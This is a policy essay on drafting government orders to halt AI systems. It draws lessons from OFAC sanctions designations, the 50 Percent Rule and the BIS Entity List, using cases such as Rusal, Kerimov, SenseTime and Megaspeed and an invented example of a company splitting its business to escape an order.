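# Sanctions designations and export entity lists as templates for naming the targets of an AI halt order

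## What an order to halt an AI system has to name

A halt order is a government order to stop training, running or offering an AI system. What the order names determines who must obey it. Governments have long faced the same problem with sanctions and export controls. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a sanctions list, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published the Entity List, a list of restricted foreign parties, since 1997. Both agencies have named companies whose business then continued through a subsidiary, a reseller or a front company, which deals in its own name on behalf of someone who wants to stay hidden. Drafters of a halt order can learn from the agencies' wording and from how companies got around it.

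The Commerce Department issued something close to a halt order in a letter of June 12, 2026. The letter led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A month later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

### Orders bind legal persons

An order to halt an AI system has to name a person who can switch it off, because an order can't be served on a model or a data centre. In business, that person is nearly always a company. A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, have obligations and be given orders separately from its owners. Two companies are separate legal persons even if they share a parent, a logo and an office.

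American courts take this separateness seriously. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), American aid groups had already won freedom from a funding condition that required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and they wanted the same protection for their foreign affiliates. The Court refused. It said it was long settled that separately incorporated organisations are "separate legal units with distinct legal rights and obligations", even when they share a name and brand. Courts do sometimes disregard the line between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but the aid groups had not asked for that. The dispute was about rights, but the principle also covers obligations, which a halt order creates.

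### The parties behind a running model

Several legal persons are usually involved in building, running and selling one AI model. A developer trains it and holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Its subsidiaries may employ the staff, own the intellectual property or sign the contracts. A cloud host rents out the chips, and another company may own the building and supply the power. Resellers offer the model to customers under their own brands.

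Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explained in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers often rent computing power because advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms want to pay for those up front. Some developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large host. The roles can also overlap. Amazon, for example, is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

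Heim and colleagues wanted governments to make hosts enforce the rules by cutting off customers that break them. Two of their drafting choices matter for a halt order. Their proposal mainly targets the legal entity that owns and operates a data centre, and the building only secondarily. They also insisted that it cover a technology company's use of its own machines, even if the company labels that use "internal provisions". Otherwise, a rule for hosts and customers would miss a developer that is its own host.

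An order that names only one link in this chain can leave the model running. In an invented example, Alder AI, Inc. employs the researchers and sells access to a model called Finch, while a sister company, Alder Compute LLC, holds the weights and the contract with the cloud host. The government orders Alder AI to stop running Finch, and Alder AI closes its website and cancels its customers' accounts. Finch is still loaded on the rented chips. Alder Compute has received no order and its contract with the host is still valid, so it can sign up a reseller the next morning. A court might later find that Alder Compute was helping Alder AI disobey, but somebody would have to prove it, and Finch could run in the meantime.

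The Lieu bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a gap of roughly this shape. After a serious incident the Secretary could order "the covered entity at issue" to stop the system or cut off its users, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobedience. A covered entity must meet three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or operates a larger system that contains one.
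- It makes that technology available to a third party.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The bill treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or a common owner controls both, but it uses the term only in the revenue test. The Alder group therefore could not avoid the threshold by splitting its income, but it might still split the other two conditions between its companies. Alder Compute operates Finch, but its only customer is its sister company, and the bill does not specify whether a sister company counts as a third party. Alder AI sells access, and its lawyers could argue that it operates nothing. The Secretary could revise the definition of a covered entity by rule and would have to do so every year. This would help more if the government noticed the gap before an emergency than during one.

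### A person, a thing or a kind of conduct

The Alder order failed because it named a person and somebody else had the model. A drafter could instead name a thing, such as a model ("Nobody may run Finch"), a product or a building, or a kind of conduct ("Nobody may train a model above a given size without a licence"). Real measures often mix people, things and conduct. The June letter went to one company and covered two models and a class of users. The Entity List holds mostly names, but BIS also lists some addresses without names, so the restriction can apply to whoever trades from them.

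People in AI policy disagree about which target works best. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the company. They object to naming models because nobody can say where one model ends and the next begins. Developers make new systems by retraining old ones, combining them or wrapping them in other software. A rule that treated every small change as a new model would be unworkable, and a looser rule could easily miss the changes that matter. Describing models by size works little better. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the size threshold in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed that same month.

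They are just as doubtful about naming uses, because legislators cannot foresee them and the wording tends to cover too much. They argue that one Texas proposal might have required a small business to complete a formal impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Companies change more slowly than models or uses, and they have been subject to law for centuries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about standing regulation, where lawmakers must describe models that nobody has built yet. A halt order usually follows an incident and can identify an existing model by its name and the servers it runs on, so their objection is much weaker on the day the order is issued. The objection applies again if, a week later, someone retrains Finch slightly and calls it Wren, because the order must then cover a model that did not exist when it was written.

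They also concede that a developer could divide its research spending among several firms so that none crosses a threshold. They answer that other fields of law have already dealt with this problem. Besides veil piercing, bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking regulators apply tests of common control. They add that so few firms work at the frontier (they count five to ten in the United States) that bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious.

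This answer seems only partly right for a halt order, because the order does not bind Alder Compute even though everyone may be able to see it. Veil piercing and pooling depend on a court's findings after the event, which is slow when the aim is to stop a system this week. A common-control test is more useful to borrow because a drafter can write it into the order from the start.

### What a sanctions list and an export list do

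The two American lists restrain their targets in different ways. When OFAC designates a person, it adds them to its List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, the SDN List. Americans must then freeze any of that person's property they hold, and may not deal with the person. The owner keeps title to a frozen bank account but cannot use it.

An Entity List entry restricts less than a sanctions designation, since it only requires a licence from BIS to send the listed party specified goods, software or technology. The items covered vary by entry, and for many parties they include everything under American export control. BIS most often presumes that it will refuse a licence. Other business with the listed party remains lawful. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) confirm that an American company may deal with a listed party, although BIS treats any such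 deal as a warning sign, and that the export rules do not in themselves forbid a bank transfer to one.

A freeze would oblige Alder AI's American bank, cloud host and resellers to stop dealing with it at once. A licence requirement would delay its next shipment of chips but would not affect its bank account or its customers.

Both lists work through other people, such as bankers, exporters and shippers, who must recognise the target when it approaches them as a customer. The lists don't order the target to do anything. Much of the practice around them therefore concerns names, aliases and ownership. A halt order also commands the developer directly, which is easy if the government knows the developer's address. The lists are more useful as a guide to dealing with everyone else in the chain.

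Governments designed sanctions and export lists mainly for foreign targets. The Entity List includes no US persons, though some other government screening lists do. The 2018 statute behind the Entity List, as quoted in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), authorises a list of "foreign persons and end uses", so it covers conduct as well as persons. The lists are useful models for drafting a halt order, but whether an official could lawfully put an American AI developer on one is a separate question.

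### Restructuring and resale

Companies escape an order in two broad ways. In a restructuring, the named company reorganizes itself or transfers its business to another company. In a resale, the company stays the same but deals with its suppliers or customers through a third party.

| Move | What happens | What the wording needs |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The same legal person trades under a new name | An identifier that survives the change, such as a registration number |
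| New subsidiary | A new legal person, which the order does not name, takes on the work | A test of ownership or control |
| Sale of shares | The company stays the same and its owners change | A duty that stays with the company, and a test that a reduced stake does not defeat |
| Sale of assets | The weights, contracts and staff go to another company | A successor clause, or an order that names the model |
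| Buying through an intermediary | Another business orders chips or computing power in its own name | A duty on suppliers to find out who the real user is |
| Selling through a reseller | Another business offers the model to the public | A duty on resellers, and notice to them |

A successor clause extends an order to whoever takes over the named party's business. Quimbee's *Kloster Speedsteel AB v. Crucible, Inc*, a summary of a 1986 appeal, describes a court order that barred the Swedish company Stora and its successors from infringing a patent. Stora then formed a subsidiary, which bought the building where Stora made the infringing products. The two companies went back to court together and argued that the judge had no power to include successors in the order.

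The Supreme Court considered an order that bound an employer's "successors and assigns" in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945). The board had ordered the employer, along with its successors and assigns, to stop certain practices, and the employer wanted those words struck out. The Court let them stand but read them narrowly. A buyer is bound if it is "merely a disguised continuance of the old employer", or if it knows of the order and joins in breaking it. Courts may not punish people who act independently and whose rights no court has judged. Three dissenting justices thought the phrase was still harmful because it would frighten off lawful buyers.

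For Finch, a successor clause should catch a shell company run by Alder's old managers, but it may well not catch a genuine competitor that buys the weights at a fair price. To reach that competitor, the government would need a statute that explicitly covers such buyers, or one that lets it forbid anyone from running the model.

A different test applies to resale. In *National Spiritual Assembly v. National Spiritual Assembly* (2010), the Seventh Circuit held that an injunction binds outsiders who know of it if they are legally identified with a party or if they aid and abet that party's violation. Legal identity fits most restructurings. A reseller has no such identity with the developer, so the government has to show that the reseller aided and abetted the developer's violation.

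That can be hard to prove against an honest trader. The law firm Steptoe describes a trademark case in which one maker of light-up signs obtained a preliminary injunction against a rival's product and began telling shops to stop selling it. The judge ruled that the injunction did not give the maker that right, because it had produced no evidence that the shops were acting in concert with the rival. An independent business with its own licensed copy of Finch would be in much the same position as those shops.

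A restricted customer may use a product without ever receiving it. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from avoiding its chip restrictions through remote computing in third countries. These customers rent time on chips that a foreign data centre bought lawfully, so a ban on shipping chips to them does not apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule instead requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain customers, identified by where they or their ultimate parent company have their headquarters.

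## OFAC designations and the 50 Percent Rule

An OFAC designation begins with an entry on the SDN List. The entry has to help people who don't know the company recognise it, even if it is trying to hide its identity. The Russian aluminium producer Rusal was on the list from April 2018 to January 2019, and OFAC (2019) published the company's entry in the notice of its removal.

| Field | Rusal's entry | What happens if the company changes its name |
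|---|---|---|
| Name | United Company RUSAL PLC | It no longer matches |
| Aliases | None | They match only names that OFAC already knew |
| Addresses | Jersey, Moscow and Hong Kong | They match until the company moves |
| Registration numbers | Registration ID 94939, plus two Hong Kong numbers | They normally still match, because the registry keeps the number |
| Programme tags | UKRAINE-EO13661 and UKRAINE-EO13662 | No help, since they only identify the executive orders behind the listing |
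| Linked to | EN+ GROUP PLC | It suggests whose other companies to look for |

Aliases matter more for people than for companies, because people's names often have many spellings. The Federal Register page with OFAC's *Publication of Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) also lists a Kuwaiti man, Hajjaj al-Ajmi, with six aliases and his date and place of birth.

The addresses and links in an OFAC entry are only leads for finding related companies. Rusal, its parent En+ Group and the power company EuroSibEnergo all gave the same address on Vasilisy Kozhinoy Street in Moscow, so an unfamiliar company at that address would be worth checking. Rusal's entry linked it to En+, and the En+ entry linked that company to Oleg Deripaska, the businessman who owned most of En+. The links show why OFAC listed each company, but they don't extend the freeze to anyone else.

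None of these fields would match a new subsidiary with its own name, number and address. OFAC relies on an ownership test, the 50 Percent Rule, to cover such subsidiaries.

### How the rule counts

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) sets out the 50 Percent Rule. A blocked person is one whose property OFAC has frozen. If blocked persons own 50 percent or more of a company, "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly", the company is blocked too, even if OFAC has never listed it. OFAC reasons that such owners have an interest in everything the company owns, and that the freeze covers all of a blocked person's interests.

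"In the aggregate" means the stakes of different blocked owners are added together. Two blocked people who own 25 percent each are enough to block a company. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014) notes that OFAC's earlier guidance did not combine stakes. Under that guidance, two blocked partners could each have held 49 percent of a company without triggering the rule.

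OFAC defines "indirectly" more narrowly than the word suggests, as ownership through companies that are themselves at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons. The test starts at the top of the ownership chain and takes each company in turn, without multiplying the percentages together. If blocked persons own 50 percent or more of a company, it is treated as blocked, and its whole stake in the next company counts toward that company's 50 percent. Otherwise, none of its stake counts.

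In the examples below, X and Y are blocked persons, and A, B and C are companies. The economic share is the figure that multiplying the ownership percentages would give.

| Holdings | Company tested | Economic share of blocked owners | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y each own 25% of A | A | 50% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, which each own 50% of C | C | 25% | No |
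| X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C | C | 12.5% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | B | 49% | No |

X can therefore have a 12.5 percent economic share in a blocked company and a 49 percent share in one that isn't blocked. This result looks arbitrary, but the rule is easy to apply because someone with the share registers can work through the chain without valuing anything or asking who makes the decisions.

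The rule also extends only from an owner to what it owns. In the Alder example, a halt order with a 50 percent rule would cover Alder AI's subsidiaries but not its sister company Alder Compute, because neither company owns the other. Alder Compute holds Finch's weights. To cover it, the order would have to name their common parent or include a separate test for companies under common ownership.

### Why ownership and not control

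The 50 Percent Rule takes effect without any announcement, so banks and suppliers have to apply it themselves, often within a day or two of a payment arriving. Ownership is usually on record, and they can check it by asking for a share register. Control is harder to establish because it is a judgement about how people behave, and they can't easily find out who influences the chief executive.

OFAC does consider control when it decides whether to list a company by name. It listed En+ for being "owned or controlled by" Deripaska. In its 2014 guidance, OFAC noted that some programmes, such as those for Cuba and Sudan, blocked more companies on the basis of ownership or control. It also advised caution with companies in which a blocked person had a large minority stake or some other means of control, because it might list them later. BIS borrowed the 50 percent threshold for its Affiliates Rule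 of September 2025, which is now suspended.

Owners can also escape an ownership threshold by selling enough shares to fall below it. If a blocked person owns 60 percent of a company and sells 11 points to an unblocked buyer, the remaining 49 percent no longer triggers the rule. However, OFAC does not recognise an unauthorised sale if the shares are in the United States or held by an American. And if OFAC has listed the company by name, selling shares does not remove the listing, so the company has to ask OFAC to take it off.

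### The En+ and Rusal restructuring

On April 6, 2018, OFAC designated Deripaska, six other oligarchs and twelve of their companies, including En+, EuroSibEnergo and Rusal, then the world's second-largest aluminium producer. Aluminium prices soared, and Rusal's subsidiaries in countries including Ireland, Jamaica and the United States would have faced closure if OFAC had not issued general licences, which allow specified dealings to continue.

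Negotiations took eight months. In December the U.S. Treasury Department (2018) told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on the three companies because they had agreed to cut Deripaska's stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent. The Russian bank VTB would take shares that he had pledged as collateral. The commodities company Glencore would exchange its Rusal shares for a stake in En+, and Deripaska would give some shares to a charitable foundation. He would receive no cash.

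That was enough to end automatic blocking, but OFAC also wanted to end his control. Its terms included the following:

- Deripaska could vote no more than 35 percent of En+'s shares. A trust would vote the rest of his stake in line with the majority of the other shareholders.
- An independent third party would vote the shares of certain holders who had family or professional ties to him.
- Eight of the twelve En+ directors would be independent of him, and he could nominate at most four. Before the sanctions, only three of the twelve had been independent.
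- Any dividends due to him would go into a blocked account.
- The companies would certify their compliance every month, and En+ and Rusal would also send OFAC their board minutes.
- No company in the En+ group could move its place of incorporation to Russia without a vote of the new board and certification to OFAC.

OFAC removed all three companies from the list on January 27, 2019, but kept the right to list them again if they broke the agreement. Deripaska himself stayed on the list. According to Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019), the removal also freed the companies that the rule had covered because the three owned 50 percent or more of them.

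German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* points out that the share swap also raised En+'s stake in Rusal to a majority, 56.88 percent. Before the swap, En+'s stake was too small on its own to block Rusal automatically, so naming Rusal made a difference. After the swap, Rusal would be blocked automatically if OFAC listed En+ again. Deripaska still had an economic share of about 26 percent in Rusal through En+ (0.4495 × 0.5688), but it did not count under the rule because En+ was no longer blocked.

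Many in Congress disliked the deal. Mondaq reported that the House voted by a wide margin to reject it, but the measure failed in the Senate. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2019), noted that the transfer of shares did little to change the companies' ties to the Russian government. A commentary published alongside the *Agreement Between En+ Group PLC, UC Rusal, and OFAC* said the signed text supported the sceptics. Treasury had suggested in its letter that Deripaska might breach the terms just by trying to influence the companies, whereas the agreement seemed to distinguish influence from control.

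These criticisms are fair, but the terms are a better model for a halt order than the threshold alone. If Alder wanted to sell Finch to a new owner and have the order lifted, the government would need regular evidence of who gave instructions after the sale, which a share register would not provide. The drawback is the time and attention this takes. OFAC vetted the proposed directors one by one and took on monthly monitoring for as long as Deripaska stayed on the list.

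### Interests that a share register does not show

OFAC can also act when a blocked person owns less than half of a company, or none of it on paper. Its definition of property covers "interests of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and a majority shareholding is only one such interest. The most important recent cases involve Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire whom OFAC designated on the same day as Deripaska.

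Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust, dates from July 2017, nine months before Kerimov's designation. It owned Definition Services in the British Virgin Islands, which owned Prosperity Investments in Guernsey. Prosperity had put $20 million into a Delaware company that GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, set up to invest in a single American business.

After the designation, lawyers advised GVA Capital that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned 50 percent of it. They also warned that Kerimov must not be involved, even indirectly, in any sale or transfer. OFAC (2025) found that the firm's managers had visited Kerimov in France in 2016 to secure the investment and knew that his nephew spoke for him. They still transferred the stake once within the trust's group of companies, tried twice to sell it, consulting the nephew each time, and tried to distribute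 the shares. OFAC imposed the maximum penalty of $215,988,868, about $2 million of which was for failing to hand over documents on time.

IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm that buys and runs data centres, is closer to the companies an AI halt order would involve. Definition committed $50 million to one of its funds. After Kerimov's designation, IPI did much of what a cautious investor would do. It consulted sanctions lawyers, checked the names in its documents against the SDN List, and obtained written assurances from Definition. The lawyers advised IPI that it did not have to freeze the account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of Definition.

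But IPI had not told its lawyers that one of its senior people had met Kerimov at his estate in Nice and knew that the nephew represented him. OFAC (2025) counted 51 payments between IPI and Definition over the following four years, and IPI settled for $11,485,352. In a third case, an attorney and former US government official who had managed a trust connected to a sanctioned oligarch settled for $1,092,000, according to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*.

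In all three cases OFAC relied heavily on what people knew from their own dealings. That is encouraging for a halt order, because staff at a cloud host may well know which engineers are behind a new customer. Such knowledge is less useful for catching a well-disguised customer whom nobody at the host has met.

This kind of enquiry can also take years. OFAC designated Kerimov in April 2018 but did not block Heritage Trust until June 2022, after learning in 2021 of a planned share transfer. By then the trust held about $1.3 billion, which OFAC said it had stopped from leaving the country. In November 2022 the U.S. Treasury Department (2022) took action against Kerimov's wider network, and OFAC listed the nephew by name. A four-year delay would matter more for an AI halt order than for frozen shares, because a model that should have been switched off could do a great deal in that time.

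The trust's grantor, Kuncha Kerimova, sued in July 2025. She said that she had created the trust for her descendants and that its terms barred Kerimov from receiving anything. According to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025), she also argued, more persuasively, that she had no way to contest the freeze, because OFAC's removal procedure is for names on the SDN List and OFAC had never listed the trust. A halt order that covers unnamed companies should give them a way to show that the government has misidentified them.

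### The 2026 guidance on sham transactions

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an advisory issued on March 31, brings these cases together. It describes a sham as a transfer or arrangement that conceals a blocked person's continuing interest in property. In one example, an oligarch transferred his jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. In another, a company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name with new nominal owners and continued its business.

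Vladimir Potanin's case shows that OFAC looks beyond ownership percentages. Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cyprus company, Sentimare, to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children. Although he no longer owned the company on paper, OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks. In June 2024 the United States designated Sentimare and the foundations on the ground that Potanin controlled them.

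The advisory lists seven warning signs:

- The terms of the deal make no commercial sense, such as a price far below market value.
- The property goes to a relative or close associate.
- The transfer has no clear purpose, or the new owner has no relevant experience.
- The ownership structure is needlessly complex and runs through higher-risk jurisdictions.
- The blocked person still helps to use, manage or dispose of the property.
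- The transfer happened shortly before or after the designation.
- People give evasive answers about the blocked person's role.

No single sign is decisive, and the advisory does not have the force of law. A sale at market price between unrelated parties is evidence to the contrary. Most of the signs would apply easily to AI. If Alder AI sold Finch's weights for a nominal sum to a company run by its former research chief, a week before a halt order, at least three of them would be present.

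American law firms took the advisory as a change of emphasis. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) contrasted it with earlier guidance, which had consistently stressed ownership. Jenner & Block called the 50 percent test "a floor, not a ceiling" for the checks a company should make. Davis Polk went further and argued that the advisory erodes the rule. This complaint has some merit, because a company that correctly finds that blocked persons own 30 percent of a customer can no longer be sure it has checked enough. But OFAC recommends the extra review only where there is information that a blocked person used to have an interest in the property, so most ordinary transactions do not need it.

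### Ownership or control in Britain and the European Union

Clyde & Co's *Calling the shots* (2023) explains that British asset freezes automatically extend to companies that a designated person owns or controls. Under Regulation 7 of the Russia sanctions regulations, a freeze covers a company if a designated person holds more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or could reasonably be expected to get their way in its affairs "by whatever means". A stake of exactly 50 percent would therefore meet the American ownership test but not the British one, although Britain's control test might still apply.

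The European Union looks at both ownership and control. Its guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint or remove most of a company's board.

The phrase "by whatever means" caused difficulty in the Court of Appeal's *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (2023), a commercial claim that two Russian banks had brought before the invasion of Ukraine. One issue was whether a designated official controls a company he does not own but can influence through his political office. The court thought that he could, accepting that control might come from political as well as corporate office, as WorldECR's *Mints sanctions judgment puts ‘control’ under spotlight* (2023) reported. On that reading, Vladimir Putin, whom Britain had designated, "could be deemed to control everything in Russia", in words quoted by WilmerHale's *Court Judgment Regarding Scope of the Ownership and Control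 Test* (2023).

If so, the British freeze might cover every company in the country, named or not. The court did not need these remarks to decide the case, so they are obiter and don't bind later judges. Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities* (2025) still discusses how to judge control without a Supreme Court ruling in the case.

A halt order with the same wording could have a similar problem. If it named a large cloud company and everything the company controlled "by whatever means", it might cover a start-up that depended on the company for all its chips, even if the two had no shares or directors in common. The start-up's customers would have to guess whether it was covered.

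Even so, control matters more than ownership for a halt order. Ownership suits sanctions because they are meant to deny someone the use of their wealth, which shares measure reasonably well. A halt order is meant to stop a model from running, and someone who owns no shares may be able to keep it running. If Alder AI moved Finch into a new company, kept 49 percent and gave the rest to its employees, the 50 Percent Rule would not apply, even though the same engineers could still run the same model on the same chips.

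The better choice probably depends on who has to apply the test. Alder's managers know who can start the model and who has the passwords, so an order can reasonably forbid them to run Finch through any company they control. A bank or cloud host outside the group knows much less, so it would be fairer to give it a 50 percent rule and an up-to-date government list of names, together with a duty not to ignore what its own staff already know.

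## The BIS Entity List and its company-by-company naming

The 50 Percent Rule freezes the assets of companies that OFAC has never heard of. For almost all of the Entity List's history, BIS has restricted only the companies it has named. This is simpler for exporters, who can search a list instead of reading share registers, but BIS has to find each new subsidiary and name it separately.

### How BIS adds a company

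The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members are the Departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury joining where appropriate, and any of them can propose a name. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the committee's rules, gives members 30 days to vote unless they all agree to wait. A majority can add an entry, but only a unanimous vote can change or remove one. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

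To list a party, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS (2008) extended the test to anyone acting on such a party's behalf. The activities need not involve American goods, so the committee can list a company that has broken no export rule.

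BIS publishes the new entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The law lets it do so without advance notice or public comment, which gives the company less time to rearrange its business. The committee can also have BIS send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified kind of transaction. In the case of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, BIS sent such letters, dated September 25, 2020, before listing the company.

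A listed company can ask the committee to remove it from the list. The restrictions stay in force while the committee considers the request, and the export regulations allow no appeal of the decision.

### What an entry restricts

Each entry gives a name or an address, and sometimes aliases, which carry the same restrictions as the main name. It also states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. An exporter needs the licence if the listed party has a role in the deal such as buyer, freight forwarder, recipient or end user. A listed company therefore cannot act as a purchasing agent for an unlisted one without a licence.

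BIS can still license many exports to a listed company. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei's entry required a licence for everything under American export control, but BIS generally granted one if the items did not support 5G networks. The law firm expected BIS to treat SMIC similarly and to refuse licences mainly for items that only the most advanced chip production needs.

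These restrictions apply to supplies, so they don't forbid a listed AI developer from training a model, releasing it or selling access to it. American companies may work with a listed university on fundamental research, as long as nobody restricts publication of the results. A developer that already has its chips can keep using them, although *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) notes that listed companies may struggle to get spare parts from the United States.

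### Affiliates outside the entry

BIS calls its traditional test the "legally distinct" standard. A listed company's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies are separate legal persons, so the restrictions don't apply to them unless BIS lists them too. A branch is part of the listed company, so the restrictions apply to it even if it trades under another name.

BIS has not always been clear about branches abroad. Its general guidance treats every branch as part of the listed company, but its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the old standard as covering only branches in the same country. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* repeats the agency's example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Before the 2025 rule, the listing generally did not cover that office.

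The standard does not protect front companies. If an affiliate, or even an unrelated company, obtains goods on behalf of a listed party, BIS considers that it has probably broken the ban on aiding a violation. BIS also encouraged exporters to take extra care when they knew that a customer was an affiliate of a listed company, by checking that the goods would not end up with that company and that the affiliate was legally separate from it.

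BIS says an exporter "must" investigate a customer at the same address as a listed company, but only encourages checks on a sister company at a different address. This seems backwards for a halt order, because common ownership is usually better evidence of who is in charge than a shared address is.

The checks also follow goods, which makes them a poor fit for AI models. If the government listed Alder AI, Alder Compute could still order chips as long as it did not pass them on to Alder AI. It would have no reason to pass them on, because it already holds Finch's weights.

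### SenseTime

BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (October 2019) listed 28 parties, including SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that specialises in computer vision. The Commerce Department said SenseTime was implicated in human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The company said it did not know of its technology being used to profile Uyghurs.

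In 2020 BIS changed its Entity List entry for SenseTime to name Beijing SenseTime, a subsidiary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Changing an entry requires a unanimous committee vote, so the change was probably deliberate. When Axios asked, a Commerce spokesperson said only that the listing of Beijing SenseTime reflected the information available.

In its August 2021 prospectus for a Hong Kong share sale, SenseTime told investors that the Entity List restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime and had not materially harmed the group. It relied on an opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* pointed out that most people had understood the blacklisting to be broader.

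SenseTime did not have to create a new company to benefit from this. Before the listing, it had already set up the operating companies named in its prospectus, which were in Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai and all sold software and related services. Their parent was in the Cayman Islands.

Beijing SenseTime was a substantial company, owning 68 of the 100 patents the group considered material. But some of its public role may have moved to Shanghai SenseTime, which replaced it in the copyright notice on SenseTime's main website between July 2021 and August 20, the day of the filing. Axios could not determine which parts of the business belonged to which company, and an American supplier would probably have had the same difficulty.

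This doesn't prove evasion. SenseTime said it applied export compliance measures to the whole group as a precaution, and its reading of the entry matched BIS's guidance. Before the government names a company in a halt order, it should find out which one holds the weights and runs the servers. If it can't find out in time, it could order the parent to stop the model throughout the group.

SenseTime also kept building models. It said in its prospectus that it had built the world's largest computer vision model, with over 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the model), and had more than 22,000 models in commercial use. BIS had listed only one subsidiary, so it is hard to know how much listing the whole group would have slowed this work, but even a broader listing would not have forbidden it.

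On December 10, 2021, 26 months after the BIS listing, the Treasury placed SenseTime Group Limited on a separate list that restricts American investment, according to SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus*. The company selling the shares had a slightly different name, SenseTime Group Inc., but the amended prospectus still ruled out offers to US investors. The Treasury's designation did not extend the export restrictions to the rest of the group.

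### Megaspeed

BIS took a broader approach to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for training AI models. US officials have been investigating whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Liang and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) give the main dates:

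| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7Road International, a Singapore company from 2015, changes its name to Megaspeed and gets a new owner |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a newly incorporated company, becomes its sole owner |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents carry out an on-site check |
| November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies |

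The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. An export listing could stop later shipments but would not remove chips already in a data centre.

BIS listed Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and four subsidiaries in the region. BIS had to name each company because it had suspended its ownership rule. Under that rule, an entry for Swiftdata alone would also have covered Megaspeed and its wholly owned subsidiary Speedmatrix.

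An ownership test would not have covered the seventh company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba but had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS did not mention Alibaba in the rule, so Alibaba's other companies could still buy American technology on the usual terms. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS based all seven listings on a significant risk of diversion and did not claim to have proved any diversion.

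BIS also listed 7Road International as an alias of both the Singapore and Thai companies, which should help suppliers recognise older contracts and invoices.

The Malaysian government quickly used the same names for a different purpose. Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reported that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The Entity List does not itself forbid operators to rent space to listed companies. If a halt order published the names of its targets, other governments could easily reuse them too.

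Officials still have to get the details right. BIS had placed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry counted only two there. The disputed company was PT Megaspeed International, whose name begins with the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company.

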